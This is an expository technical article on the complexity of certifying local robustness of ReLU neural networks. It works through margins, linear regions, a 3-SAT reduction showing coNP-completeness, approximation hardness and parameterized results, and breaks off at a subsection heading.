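# Certifying Local Robustness of Piecewise-Linear Neural Networks: Why It Is NP-Hard and How Verifiers Approach It

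## Local robustness and the distance to the decision boundary

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns one class from a fixed list. Certifying its local robustness means proving that it returns the same class for every input close to a given one. This matters because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that the network gets wrong even though they differ only slightly, often imperceptibly, from one it gets right. Testing cannot rule them out, because even a tiny neighbourhood of an image contains too many inputs to try, whereas a proof covers the whole neighbourhood.

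Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, examined a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They let each pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 4.38% of the test images, they found a change that makes the network misclassify the image. For all the others, they proved that no such change exists.

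### Classifiers, margins and balls

The network computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. Call the class it returns at the input x₀ the predicted class, and every other class a rival. Each rival has a margin function g(x), which is the predicted class's score at x minus the rival's score at x. The prediction stays the same as long as every margin function is positive. A digit classifier has nine rivals and so nine margin functions, and a proof can treat them separately.

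The distance between an input x and x₀ is measured by a norm of their difference, δ = x − x₀. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any coordinate. The ball of radius ε around x₀ contains every input for which the norm of δ is at most ε. In two dimensions, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond, the ℓ2 ball a disc and the ℓ∞ ball a square. For the same radius, the diamond lies inside the disc and the disc inside the square, so robustness on the square implies robustness on the other two. For images, the ℓ∞ ball allows every pixel to change by up to ε independently, while the ℓ1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes across all pixels to ε. It is doubtful that any of these norms captures what people mean by similar images. Carlini, Katz and colleagues acknowledge this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted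 Adversarial Examples* (2017), but use ℓ1 and ℓ∞ for consistency with earlier work.

A classifier is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if it assigns every input within distance ε of x₀ the same class as x₀. The boundary distance of x₀, also known as the minimum adversarial distortion, is the distance from x₀ to the nearest point where the predicted class changes.

Both notions are local, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) identifies two drawbacks. A proof at one input may not hold at another, and somebody has to choose an acceptable ε for each input. For example, an image halfway between a 4 and a 9 should have a small boundary distance. Robustness also does not imply correctness, since a network that returns "7" for every image is robust everywhere.

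### ReLU networks and their linear regions

A neuron's pre-activation z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. In a ReLU network, the neuron outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so negative values become zero and positive ones stay unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The last layer usually has no ReLU and outputs its pre-activations as scores.

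A ReLU is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. The activation pattern of an input lists which ReLUs are active there. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU either copies z or returns 0, so the network computes one linear function plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. The region has flat faces because "z is positive" is a linear inequality in the input as long as the neurons in earlier layers keep their states. The function g is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of flat pieces joined at their edges.

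Other common components can also be built from ReLUs. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant such as 0.01 instead of returning zero, equals ReLU(z) − 0.01·ReLU(−z). Max-pooling, which image networks use to keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, can be built from pairwise maxima. Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), give a three-neuron network that computes max(x₁, x₂) as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), and the maximum of more values can be computed by taking two at a time.

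With k ReLUs there are at most 2ᵏ activation patterns, and in the worst case an exact method has to check all of them. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied have 300 ReLUs each, so the bound is 2³⁰⁰, a 91-digit number. The count is much lower within a small ball. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, sort the neurons by the range their pre-activations can take while the input stays in the ball. Some neurons are always active, some are always inactive, and the rest, called unstable, can be either. Only the unstable neurons create separate cases.

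### A network with two neurons

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the margin function

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

at the input (0, 0). One can read it as a two-class network in which the predicted class always scores 1 and the rival scores the sum of the two ReLUs. At the origin both ReLUs return 0, so g = 1 and the prediction holds. However small the ball, both pre-activations take both signs inside it, so both neurons are unstable. That leaves four activation patterns. The distances and minima in the table use the ℓ∞ norm.

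| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Linear region | g in the region | Nearest point with g = 0 | Lowest g at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | x₁ ≤ −x₂ and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 1 | none | 1 |
| active | inactive | x₁ > −x₂ and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | (1/2, 1/2), distance 1/2 | 0.2 at (0.4, 0.4) |
| inactive | active | x₁ ≤ −x₂ and x₁ > x₂ | 1 − x₁ + x₂ | (1/2, −1/2), distance 1/2 | 0.2 at (0.4, −0.4) |
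| active | active | x₁ > −x₂ and x₁ > x₂ | 1 − 2x₁ | (1/2, 0), distance 1/2 | 0.2 at (0.4, 0) |

In the second row, neither coordinate can exceed the radius ε, so x₁ + x₂ is at most 2ε and g is at least 1 − 2ε. The corner (ε, ε) lies in the region and attains this bound. The third row is the mirror image of the second, and in the fourth row x₁ ≤ ε gives the same bound directly. The minimum of g over the whole ball is 1 − 2ε, which first reaches zero at ε = 1/2, the distance to the decision boundary. At ε = 0.4 the minimum is 0.2, so the network is robust at that radius. Estimates of the minimum that take less computation can be compared with this exact value.

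The ℓ1 and ℓ2 boundary distances also happen to be 1/2, since (1/2, 0) is the nearest boundary point in those norms too.

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) gives a simple test that can sometimes find the distance to the decision boundary from a single linear region. The test compares the distance from the input to the decision boundary of the linear function in its region with the distance from the input to the edge of that region. If the first distance is no larger than the second, it is the true distance to the network's decision boundary, because any nearer boundary point would have to lie in the same region. The test succeeds at the input (0.4, 0), where the line x₁ = 1/2 is 0.1 away in the ℓ∞ norm and the edge of the region is 0.2 away. It is inconclusive at the origin, where all four regions meet and the distance to the edge is zero.

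### When the radius equals the distance

At ε = 1/2 the ball touches the boundary, and at the points of contact g is exactly 0, so the two classes tie. Whether the network counts as robust at this radius depends on how ties are handled. Katz and colleagues assign a class only when its score strictly exceeds every other, so a tie already violates robustness. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) assigns ties to the class with the smallest index, so every input gets a class. Under the strict rule, the network is robust at radius ε exactly when ε < d, where d is the distance to the boundary. If ties go to the predicted class, the example above is also robust at 1/2.

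The two rules usually differ only at that one radius, but they can differ by much more. For example, a ReLU network can compute the margin g(x) = |x − 1|, which touches zero at x = 1 and then rises again. From the input 0, the strict rule gives a boundary distance of 1, while the lenient rule gives infinity because the rival class never scores higher.

Published definitions of the distance differ on whether they allow ties. *FormuEvo* (2026), a paper on formulations for integer programming, minimises the distortion over inputs where the rival scores at least as much as the true class, which matches the strict rule. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) allows ties, taking the largest ε at which no rival's score exceeds the true one anywhere in the ball. In a trained network, it would be a coincidence for a rival's score to equal the true class's without exceeding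 it nearby, but a proof about all networks must use one rule consistently.

### From yes/no answers to the exact distance

Anyone who knows the distance d to the decision boundary can determine whether the network is robust at any radius ε by comparing ε with d. Finding d from the answers to such robustness questions takes more work.

A procedure that answers such yes/no questions correctly can be used to approximate d by binary search. The search starts with a radius at which the network is robust and one at which it is not, tests the midpoint, keeps the half that must contain d, and repeats. Carlini and colleagues did this with Reluplex, an exact verifier from 2017, starting with the interval from 0 to the distance of a known adversarial example and stopping once the gap fell below 0.001. From an upper end of 0.042, a typical starting distance in their tests, this takes six questions.

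This bisection gives d to any desired precision. For the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms it can give d exactly, because d is then a fraction with a bounded number of digits. For a fixed activation pattern, finding the nearest point in its region where the prediction fails is a linear program, a kind of problem that known algorithms solve efficiently. In the ℓ∞ version, the unknowns are the coordinates of x and a number t, and the objective is to minimise t. The linear constraints require every pre-activation to have the sign the pattern prescribes, g(x) to be at most 0, and every coordinate of x to lie within t of the corresponding coordinate of x₀. The ℓ1 version needs one extra unknown per coordinate. The distance d is the smallest optimum over all patterns.

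A linear program of this form attains its optimum at a corner, where the solution satisfies a square system of linear equations. Cramer's rule writes that solution as a ratio of determinants, and Hadamard's inequality limits the size of a determinant. *Linear Programming using Limited-Precision Oracles* (2019) combines the two to bound the denominators. If the weights are rational, as stored weights always are, then d = p/q, where p and q are integers no larger than some N that can be computed before solving the program. N may be enormous, but its number of digits grows only polynomially with the size of the network's description.

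Two different fractions with denominators up to N lie at least 1/N² apart. Bisection down to an interval shorter than that leaves a single candidate, and *Packing Linear Programs and Fractional Knapsack using Comparison Oracles* (2026) describes how continued fractions recover it in polynomial time. Starting from radius N, this takes about 3·log₂ N questions. (If the network is still robust at radius N, there is no boundary at all and d is infinite.)

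In the two-neuron example, the determinants never exceed 4, so N = 4 and the target width is below 1/16. The network is not robust at radii 4, 2, 1 and 1/2, but it is robust at 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and 15/32. After these eight checks, d is greater than 15/32 and at most 1/2, and the only fraction in that range with numerator and denominator up to 4 is 1/2. The tie at radius 1/2 causes no error under the strict rule, because a "no" at any radius means that d is at most that radius, so the interval always includes its upper end.

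Plain bisection is slightly wasteful. *Fast Rational Search via Stern-Brocot Tree* (Weyers and Vinodchandran, 2025) cites a 2003 algorithm that finds a fraction between 0 and 1 with denominator at most n in about 2·log₂ n comparisons, which is the best possible up to a constant. The paper's own method needs at most about 2.58·log₂ n comparisons but works without knowing n beforehand.

Certifying robustness and measuring the distance to the boundary are thus equally hard, up to a polynomial number of certification queries. This argument does not directly cover the ℓ2 norm, because the ℓ2 ball is round, so the constraints are no longer linear and the distance may be irrational. In the second region of the example, taken alone, the nearest boundary point is at ℓ2 distance 1/√2. Bisection can still approximate d to any precision.

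### Attacks from above, certificates from below

Computing the exact distance d to the decision boundary takes a lot of computation, so most practical methods bound it from only one side. An attack searches the ball for an input that changes the class. If it finds one at distance r, then d is at most r, but if it finds none, one may still exist.

The example shows how easily that happens. Many attacks move in the direction in which g falls fastest, opposite to its gradient. At the origin both ReLUs are inactive, so the gradient is zero under the usual convention. An attack that starts there never moves, even at ε = 10, although the boundary is only 1/2 to the right. Starting from a random point in the ball helps, but a quarter of the ball lies in the flat region where g = 1.

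A certified radius is a lower bound on d, the distance to the decision boundary, because some method has proved that the class cannot change within that radius. The smallest perturbation that an attack has found to change the class gives an upper bound. The exact value of d between these bounds remains unknown.

Carlini and colleagues compared the adversarial examples found by a strong attack with the nearest ones that exist, on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They ran 90 searches for the nearest example under the ℓ∞ norm, each for one image and one target class. In the 38 searches that finished, the attack's examples lay at an average distance of 0.042 and the provably nearest ones at 0.038, but in many individual cases the nearest example was 30 or 40 percent closer than the attack's. The attack's average distance over all 90 was 0.063, so the 38 were not a random sample,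 and the average gap mainly describes inputs close to the boundary. Weng and colleagues compared their fast lower bounds with exact distances on small networks. The bounds were two to three times too small but took less than a ten-thousandth of the computing time.

A verifier is sound if it never calls a non-robust input robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers either "robust" or "not robust". A program can be sound but useless if it answers "unknown" to every input. It is not sound if it answers "robust" whenever an attack fails. Reluplex is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but this makes it slow, and 52 of the 90 searches above ran out of time.

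### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory classifies yes/no problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input length. A problem is in NP if every input whose answer is "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding that evidence takes much longer. A problem is in coNP if the same is true of every input whose answer is "no".

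A polynomial reduction from problem A to problem B turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for B then gives one for A, so B is at least as hard as A. (The bisection argument is a looser kind of reduction, since it relies on the answers to many instances of B.) A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

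Deciding whether some input within ε changes the class is in NP. The simplest proof uses that input as the certificate, as the original Reluplex paper did, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found a gap in this reasoning. Inputs are real numbers, and without further argument nothing guarantees that a suitable one has a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern as the certificate, with one bit per ReLU. Given the pattern, the checker solves a linear program to see whether a suitable input exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) uses the same linear program to show that a well-chosen adversarial input is also a valid certificate, because if the program has a solution, it has a rational one of polynomial length.

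*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) extends the pattern argument to classification robustness under the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, for every piecewise-linear activation function. Ties are again not a problem, because linear programs with strict inequalities are also solvable in polynomial time.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Certification is the complementary problem of deciding whether none exists, so it is coNP-complete, although many papers loosely call it NP-complete. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) notes that a coNP-complete problem also has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

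## Why exact certification is NP-hard

We can prove that certification is NP-hard by rewriting each instance of a known NP-hard problem, usually 3-SAT, as a network, an input and a radius. A 3-SAT formula has n variables X₁, …, Xₙ, each either true or false, and m clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. For instance, the clause "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃" is false only when X₁ and X₂ are false and X₃ is true. The problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. Checking one assignment is quick, but there are 2ⁿ of them.

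*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) describes a network that makes the reduction short. The paper is a single-author technical report that acknowledges substantial use of language models in exploring the proof and drafting the text. Its main theorem is that the problem remains NP-hard under small random changes to the weights, but the basic hardness result needs only one identity from the paper, which a reader can check by hand.

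### From a formula to a network

Each variable Xᵢ gets an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The value ℓ of a literal is xᵢ if the literal is Xᵢ, and 1 − xᵢ if it is "not Xᵢ". Every clause gets four ReLUs:

- Three literal units, one per literal, compute ReLU(ℓ − 1/2). Each has output weight 2/3.
- One overflow unit computes ReLU(L − 1/3), where L is the average of the clause's three literal values. Its output weight is −1.

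The network sums these weighted outputs over all clauses to get s(x). It has one hidden layer with 4m ReLUs, and a program can construct it in a single pass over the formula.

Suppose first that every input is exactly 0 or 1. A clause's contribution to s then depends only on how many of its literals are true.

| True literals | From the literal units | From the overflow unit | Contribution of the clause |
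|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

A true clause contributes 1/3 and a false one contributes 0. Without the overflow unit, a clause with three true literals would count three times as much as a clause with one, so the total could be high even when a clause is false. If an assignment leaves u of the m clauses false, the total is (m − u)/3.

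### Why fractional inputs do not help

The network also accepts coordinate values such as 0.3, which stand for neither true nor false. The reduction would fail if an input with such values scored higher than every true/false assignment. To rule this out, we round each xᵢ to 1 if it is at least 1/2 and to 0 otherwise, and compare the scores before and after.

Let δᵢ be the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. For a literal on Xᵢ, the distance of ℓ from 1/2 is 1/2 − δᵢ. Since ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2 for every number t, the weighted output of its literal unit is

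(2/3)·ReLU(ℓ − 1/2) = (ℓ − 1/2)/3 + (1/2 − δᵢ)/3 = (ℓ − δᵢ)/3.

The three literal units of a clause therefore add up to L − Δ, where Δ is the average of the three δ values. Subtracting the overflow unit turns L into min(L, 1/3), so the clause contributes

min(L, 1/3) − Δ.

If the clause is true after rounding, it contributes 1/3. Before rounding it contributed at most 1/3, because Δ is never negative. If the clause is false after rounding, each of its three literal values was at most 1/2 before rounding and therefore equal to its own δ. So L = Δ, and the contribution was min(Δ, 1/3) − Δ, which is at most 0, while after rounding it is exactly 0.

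Rounding thus never lowers the contribution of any clause, and some 0/1 input always attains the maximum. Writing u* for the fewest clauses that any assignment leaves false,

the maximum of s over the box = (m − u*)/3.

Soltanalian proves this by summing over the whole formula, although the same algebra works one clause at a time. Soltanalian also tests the identity on 18 random formulas with 18 to 47 clauses, finding u* by trying every assignment and the network's maximum with an integer-programming solver. The identity holds to within 10⁻¹⁴.

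### From the maximum to local robustness

The box in which every input lies between 0 and 1 is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around the point (1/2, …, 1/2). At that centre every literal unit outputs 0 and every overflow unit outputs 1/6, so s = −m/6.

We now build a two-class network in which the predicted class always scores m/3 − 1/6 and the rival scores s(x). The margin function g(x) = m/3 − 1/6 − s(x) is positive at the centre, and by the identity its minimum over the ball is u*/3 − 1/6. If the formula is satisfiable, u* is 0 and the minimum is −1/6, so an adversarial input exists. If it is unsatisfiable, u* is at least 1 and the minimum is at least 1/6, so the network is robust. Soltanalian states the result for a threshold on a box, and this robustness version follows directly from the identity.

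The minimum is never between −1/6 and 1/6, so the result does not depend on how ties are handled. An estimate of the minimum with an error below 1/6 would also show whether the formula is satisfiable, so approximating the minimum that closely is NP-hard too. Computing the distance from the centre to the boundary is also NP-hard, because this distance is below 1/2 if the formula is satisfiable and above 1/2 if it is not.

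The argument also works for other norms if we first replace each input xᵢ with ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(xᵢ − 1), which clips it to [0, 1]. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls of radius n/2 around the centre of the box both contain the whole box, so the modified network takes the same set of values on each ball as on the box. Wurm uses layers of this kind to transfer hardness between norms.

### Eight clauses on three variables

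Soltanalian's smallest example has three variables and all eight clauses that contain each variable once, either plain or negated. Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so u* = 1. The network has 32 ReLUs. The rival's highest score is 7/3, which is less than the predicted class's score of 8/3 − 1/6 = 5/2, so the network is robust at radius 1/2.

Replacing the clause "X₁ or X₂ or X₃" with a second copy of "not X₁ or not X₂ or not X₃" makes the formula satisfiable, because every clause is then true when all three variables are false. The rival scores 8/3 at the corner (0, 0, 0), which is more than 5/2, so the network is not robust.

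Near the centre nothing distinguishes the two networks. As long as every input lies between 1/3 and 2/3, every literal value is at least 1/3, and each clause contributes 1/3 − Δ regardless of which of its literals are negated. Both networks then compute

s(x) = 8/3 − (8/3)(δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃),

so they are the same function on the whole ball of radius 1/6. An attack that follows the gradient from a point in this ball gets no hint about which of the eight corners to try, or whether any of them is adversarial.

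The formula for s also gives the boundary distance of the second network. Outside the small ball, the formula is an upper bound on s, and it is exact on the line from the centre to (0, 0, 0). The rival can therefore win only where δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ is below 1/16. The nearest such inputs lie just beyond (1/48, 1/48, 1/48), so the boundary distance is 1/2 − 1/48 = 23/48. All the adversarial inputs are in one corner and fill less than 1/24,000 of the ball, so random sampling would easily miss them.

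### Why counting linear regions is not a proof

Showing that certification is hard takes more than counting activation patterns, although the count is a common explanation. A network with k ReLUs can produce 2ᵏ patterns, too many to check when k is large, and *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that solvers which split every ReLU into two cases do run into this worst case in practice. That shows only that this method is slow, since a faster one might not check the patterns one by one.

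Removing the overflow units from the network above gives a counterexample. The remaining literal units divide the box into 2ⁿ linear regions, because the units for each variable switch on or off at xᵢ = 1/2. But the maximum is easy to find, because the score is now a sum of n functions that each depend on a single input. If Xᵢ occurs p times plain and q times negated, its part of the score is p/3 at xᵢ = 1 and q/3 at xᵢ = 0, and no value in between gives more than the larger of these. One pass over the formula is therefore enough to find the best value for every variable.

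The full problem is hard because each overflow unit depends on up to three inputs. The best choice for one variable then depends on the choices for others, which depend on further variables through other clauses.

Hardness still requires many regions. If only a few intersect the ball, a verifier can list them by adding one neuron at a time and then solve a linear program for each.

### Why the search for an adversarial input is in NP

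The reduction shows that deciding whether an adversarial input exists is at least as hard as 3-SAT. The problem is also in NP, so it is no harder than 3-SAT, up to polynomial factors. The evidence for a "yes" is the activation pattern at an adversarial input and, if there are several rival classes, the one that wins there. A checker tests this evidence by solving a linear program that minimises g over the part of the ball where the network has that pattern. With separate variables for each neuron's pre-activation and output, the program's size is proportional to the network's.

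In the satisfiable example, the evidence is 32 bits long, with one bit for each of the 24 literal units and eight overflow units. At the corner (0, 0, 0), 15 literal units and five overflow units are active. The other three overflow units are exactly at 0 and can count as active or inactive. The linear program for this pattern returns g = −1/6.

Wurm points out that this membership proof fails for the ℓ2 norm, although the hardness remains.

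### Why a proof of robustness may be long

Disproving robustness takes only one counterexample. Running the second eight-clause network once at the point (0, 0, 0) proves that it is not robust, whereas a proof that the first network is robust has to cover every point in the ball.

Here the proof is short because the eight clauses follow an obvious pattern, but nobody knows how to write a short proof of robustness in general. If every robust network had a short proof that a computer could check in polynomial time, certification would be in NP. Since certification is coNP-complete, NP would then equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. An exact verifier can produce a compact counterexample whenever one exists, but its proof of robustness may have to be a very long list of cases.

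*Iterated Narrow Networks* names Marabou and α,β-CROWN as examples of verifiers that answer the coNP-complete question. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) uses the looser label "NP-complete". The difference rarely matters for running time, since swapping "yes" and "no" answers takes no extra time, but it matters when a verifier is supposed to produce a proof.

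### How the proof developed

Katz and colleagues gave the original proof in an appendix to the Reluplex paper. They reduced 3-SAT to the more general question of whether a network has an input that, together with its output, satisfies given linear constraints. For each clause, their network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − v), where v is the sum of the three literal values. When the inputs are 0 or 1, the result is 1 for a true clause and 0 for a false one. The output constraint requires these results to add up to the number of clauses.

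Fractional inputs break this construction. If every input is 1/2, the literal values in each clause add up to 3/2, so every clause counts as true and even an unsatisfiable formula appears satisfiable. To prevent this, Katz and colleagues tried to restrict each input x to values near 0 or 1 by requiring ReLU(η − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + η) to lie between 0 and η, where η is a tiny constant.

Sälzer and Lange found that this requirement excludes nothing. At x = 2η, for instance, both ReLUs return 0, which is within the permitted range. They replaced it with ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) = 1/2. The left side is the distance from x to 1/2, so the equation holds only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues fixed the flaw slightly differently in an extended version from 2021. According to Sälzer and Lange, a separate 2018 proof by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska also failed to force real inputs to behave like true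 and false. As Sälzer and Lange noted, these flaws did not put the theorem itself in doubt.

The other half of the Reluplex proof, membership in NP, lacked a bound on the length of a suitable input, and the extended version did not supply one. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) derived this bound from their linear program.

Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem is already hard for much simpler networks, with one hidden layer and one output. Their network adds up |xᵢ − 1/2| over all n variables. This sum is at most n/2 and equals n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1. For each clause, the network subtracts ReLU(1 − v), which is 1 if the clause is false at such an input and 0 if it is true. The output can therefore reach n/2 within the box only if the formula is satisfiable. Another of their constructions uses only three different weights, one negative,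 one zero and one positive, and the problem remains hard whatever the sizes of the two nonzero weights.

The network with one hidden layer settles their question about input and output constraints, but it is awkward for a proof about robustness. The natural margin function, n/2 minus the output, would be 0 at satisfying assignments and never negative, so the answer would depend entirely on the rule for ties. Wurm proved that local robustness of a classification is coNP-complete through a chain of reductions. One problem in the chain is deciding whether two networks compute the same function, and the step from that problem to local robustness uses an infinite radius. Soltanalian's network gives a more direct proof, with a finite radius and a margin that stays away from 0.

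### Soundness, completeness and speed

If a verifier were sound, complete and polynomial-time on every ReLU network, one could solve 3-SAT in polynomial time by building the formula's network, running the verifier at radius 1/2 and reading "not robust" as "satisfiable". P would then equal NP. So unless P = NP, every verifier lacks at least one of the three properties. This holds even for networks with a single hidden layer whose neurons each have at most three inputs, because the reduction uses only such networks.

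Most verifiers keep soundness and give up either completeness or polynomial running time. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* describes the choice as one between branch and bound, which is complete but takes exponential time in the worst case, and a polynomial-time relaxation, which is incomplete. P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time exact certification. A stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, says that 3-SAT takes exponential time, and it implies that exact certification does too in the worst case.

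Unless P = NP, every sound polynomial-time verifier fails to certify infinitely many robust networks. If it failed on only finitely many, adding a table of the correct answers for those networks would make it complete while still running in polynomial time, which would imply P = NP because exact certification is NP-hard.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all networks, and the networks in the reduction encode logic puzzles and were not trained on data. Soltanalian explicitly makes no prediction about how long verifiers take on trained networks. When Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex on their aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it could ignore or discard many of the 300 ReLUs during the search, which made the search space at least ten times smaller, and they proved several properties of these networks. However, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026)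 notes that, despite considerable progress in complete verification, difficult properties often still can't be verified with a reasonable amount of computation.

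## Which restrictions make the problem easier

The hardness proof covers exact answers on arbitrary ReLU networks. Certification becomes easier if few neurons are unstable, if the margin function is convex, or if the network has both few inputs and few layers. Accepting an approximate answer, limiting each layer to four neurons, or adding a little random noise to the weights does not make it easier.

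### Approximating the boundary distance

A verifier might only have to return a certified radius that is not much smaller than the boundary distance. The approximation ratio is the boundary distance divided by the certified radius. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of at most (1 − o(1)) ln n for every network under the ℓ1 norm, where o(1) is a term that goes to zero as n grows.

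They start from Set Cover, a problem that gives n elements and d sets and asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element. Call this number t. Earlier work had shown that approximating t within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n is NP-hard. The reduction builds a network with one input xⱼ per set and uses the origin as the starting point. The network computes the rival's lead, −g, in three steps:

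- For each set, it computes aⱼ = ReLU(xⱼ − 1 + 1/d) − ReLU(1/d − xⱼ). This is positive if xⱼ is above 1 − 1/d, negative if xⱼ is below 1/d, and zero in between.
- For each element, it takes the maximum of aⱼ over the sets that contain the element.
- The output is the minimum of these maxima over all elements.

At the origin the output is −1/d, so the prediction holds. The rival class scores higher exactly where the sets with xⱼ above 1 − 1/d together contain every element. That takes at least t sets, and raising t suitable inputs above this threshold is enough, so the ℓ1 boundary distance is t(1 − 1/d) if ties go to the predicted class. Under the strict rule the distance is t/d, because the output reaches zero as soon as those inputs reach 1/d. Either distance is a known multiple of t, so an approximation of it gives an equally good approximation of t.

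For example, with elements 1 to 4 and sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, the first and third sets together contain every element and no single set does, so t = 2. The smallest perturbation that changes the class raises x₁ and x₃ just above 2/3, so the boundary distance is 4/3.

The theorem is stated with n as the number of neurons, but in the proof n is the number of elements to be covered. The network has more neurons than elements, so the constant in front of the logarithm is smaller when n counts neurons. The proof also works only for ℓ1. Under ℓ∞, raising every input by the same amount gives the same distance as raising just one, so the distance would be 1 − 1/d regardless of how many sets a cover needs.

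The 3-SAT network from the previous section gives a much stronger bound, and for every norm. The construction clips the network's inputs to [0, 1] as before, then adds ReLU(x₁ − M) to the rival's score for some huge M. If the formula is satisfiable, the ℓ∞ boundary distance from the centre is below 1/2. Otherwise, the rival can have the higher score only where x₁ is above M, so the distance is more than M − 1/2. Since M = 2ⁿ takes only n + 1 bits to write down, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an exponentially large approximation ratio unless P = NP. These networks are more artificial than those of Weng and colleagues because they need enormous constants.

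The same limits apply to attacks. If an attack always found an adversarial example within α times the distance to the decision boundary, dividing the distance to that example by α would give a certified radius within a factor of α of the true distance. Useful bounds are still possible for particular networks, such as those that Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lin method gave on small networks.

Estimating the margin is no easier than estimating the distance. Estimating the lowest margin with an error below 1/6 is NP-hard, by the earlier argument with the 3-SAT network. Estimating a network's maximum output within any factor is also NP-hard. Subtracting m/3 − 1/6 from the 3-SAT network's score s and applying one more ReLU gives a network whose maximum is 1/6 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it is not, and an estimate within any factor tells the two apart. Froese, Grillo and Skutella had already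 proved this result, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) extended it to networks with few inputs.

### Few inputs and few layers

Let d be the number of inputs and n the number of neurons in each hidden layer. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive at a hyperplane. In d dimensions, n hyperplanes create at most on the order of nᵈ regions, which is far fewer than the 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons when d is small. For instance, 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions.

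The first layer is linear within each of these regions, so the second-layer neurons also switch at hyperplanes there and divide the region into at most about nᵈ parts. Repeating this for every hidden layer gives about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. For fixed d and ℓ, listing the regions and solving one linear program in each takes polynomial time.

The exponent grows quickly, though. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Counting regions this way gives a bound of about 10³⁸, which is far below the roughly 10⁹⁰ activation patterns but still far too many regions to list.

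A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of n. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d)·Nᶜ, where N is the length of the input, f can be any function, and the constant c does not depend on d. With n = 1,000 and d = 10, 2ᵈ·n is about a million steps, while nᵈ is 10³⁰. Some questions about ReLU networks are fixed-parameter tractable in d. For example, whether a network with one hidden layer ever produces the same output for two different inputs can be decided in time (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial in N.

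Parameterized complexity also has a counterpart to NP-hardness, based on the W-hierarchy. Its classes W[1], W[2] and so on contain problems that ask whether some k items satisfy a condition. A Boolean circuit of bounded depth checks the condition, and W[t] allows at most t gates with three or more inputs on any path through the circuit. Most researchers believe that no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable. One W[1]-hard problem is Clique, which asks whether a graph contains k nodes that are all connected to each other.

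Sharper lower bounds follow from the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^o(v). If ETH is true, no algorithm solves Clique in time f(k)·N^o(k) either.

Froese and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether a network's output is positive anywhere. For every fixed ℓ ≥ 2, the problem is W[ℓ−1]-hard in the number of inputs d, and under ETH no algorithm solves it in time f(d)·N^o(d). Enumerating the regions is therefore close to optimal. Their paper first appeared at ICLR 2026, and the extended version of September 2026 covers deeper networks.

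#### How a graph becomes a network with few inputs

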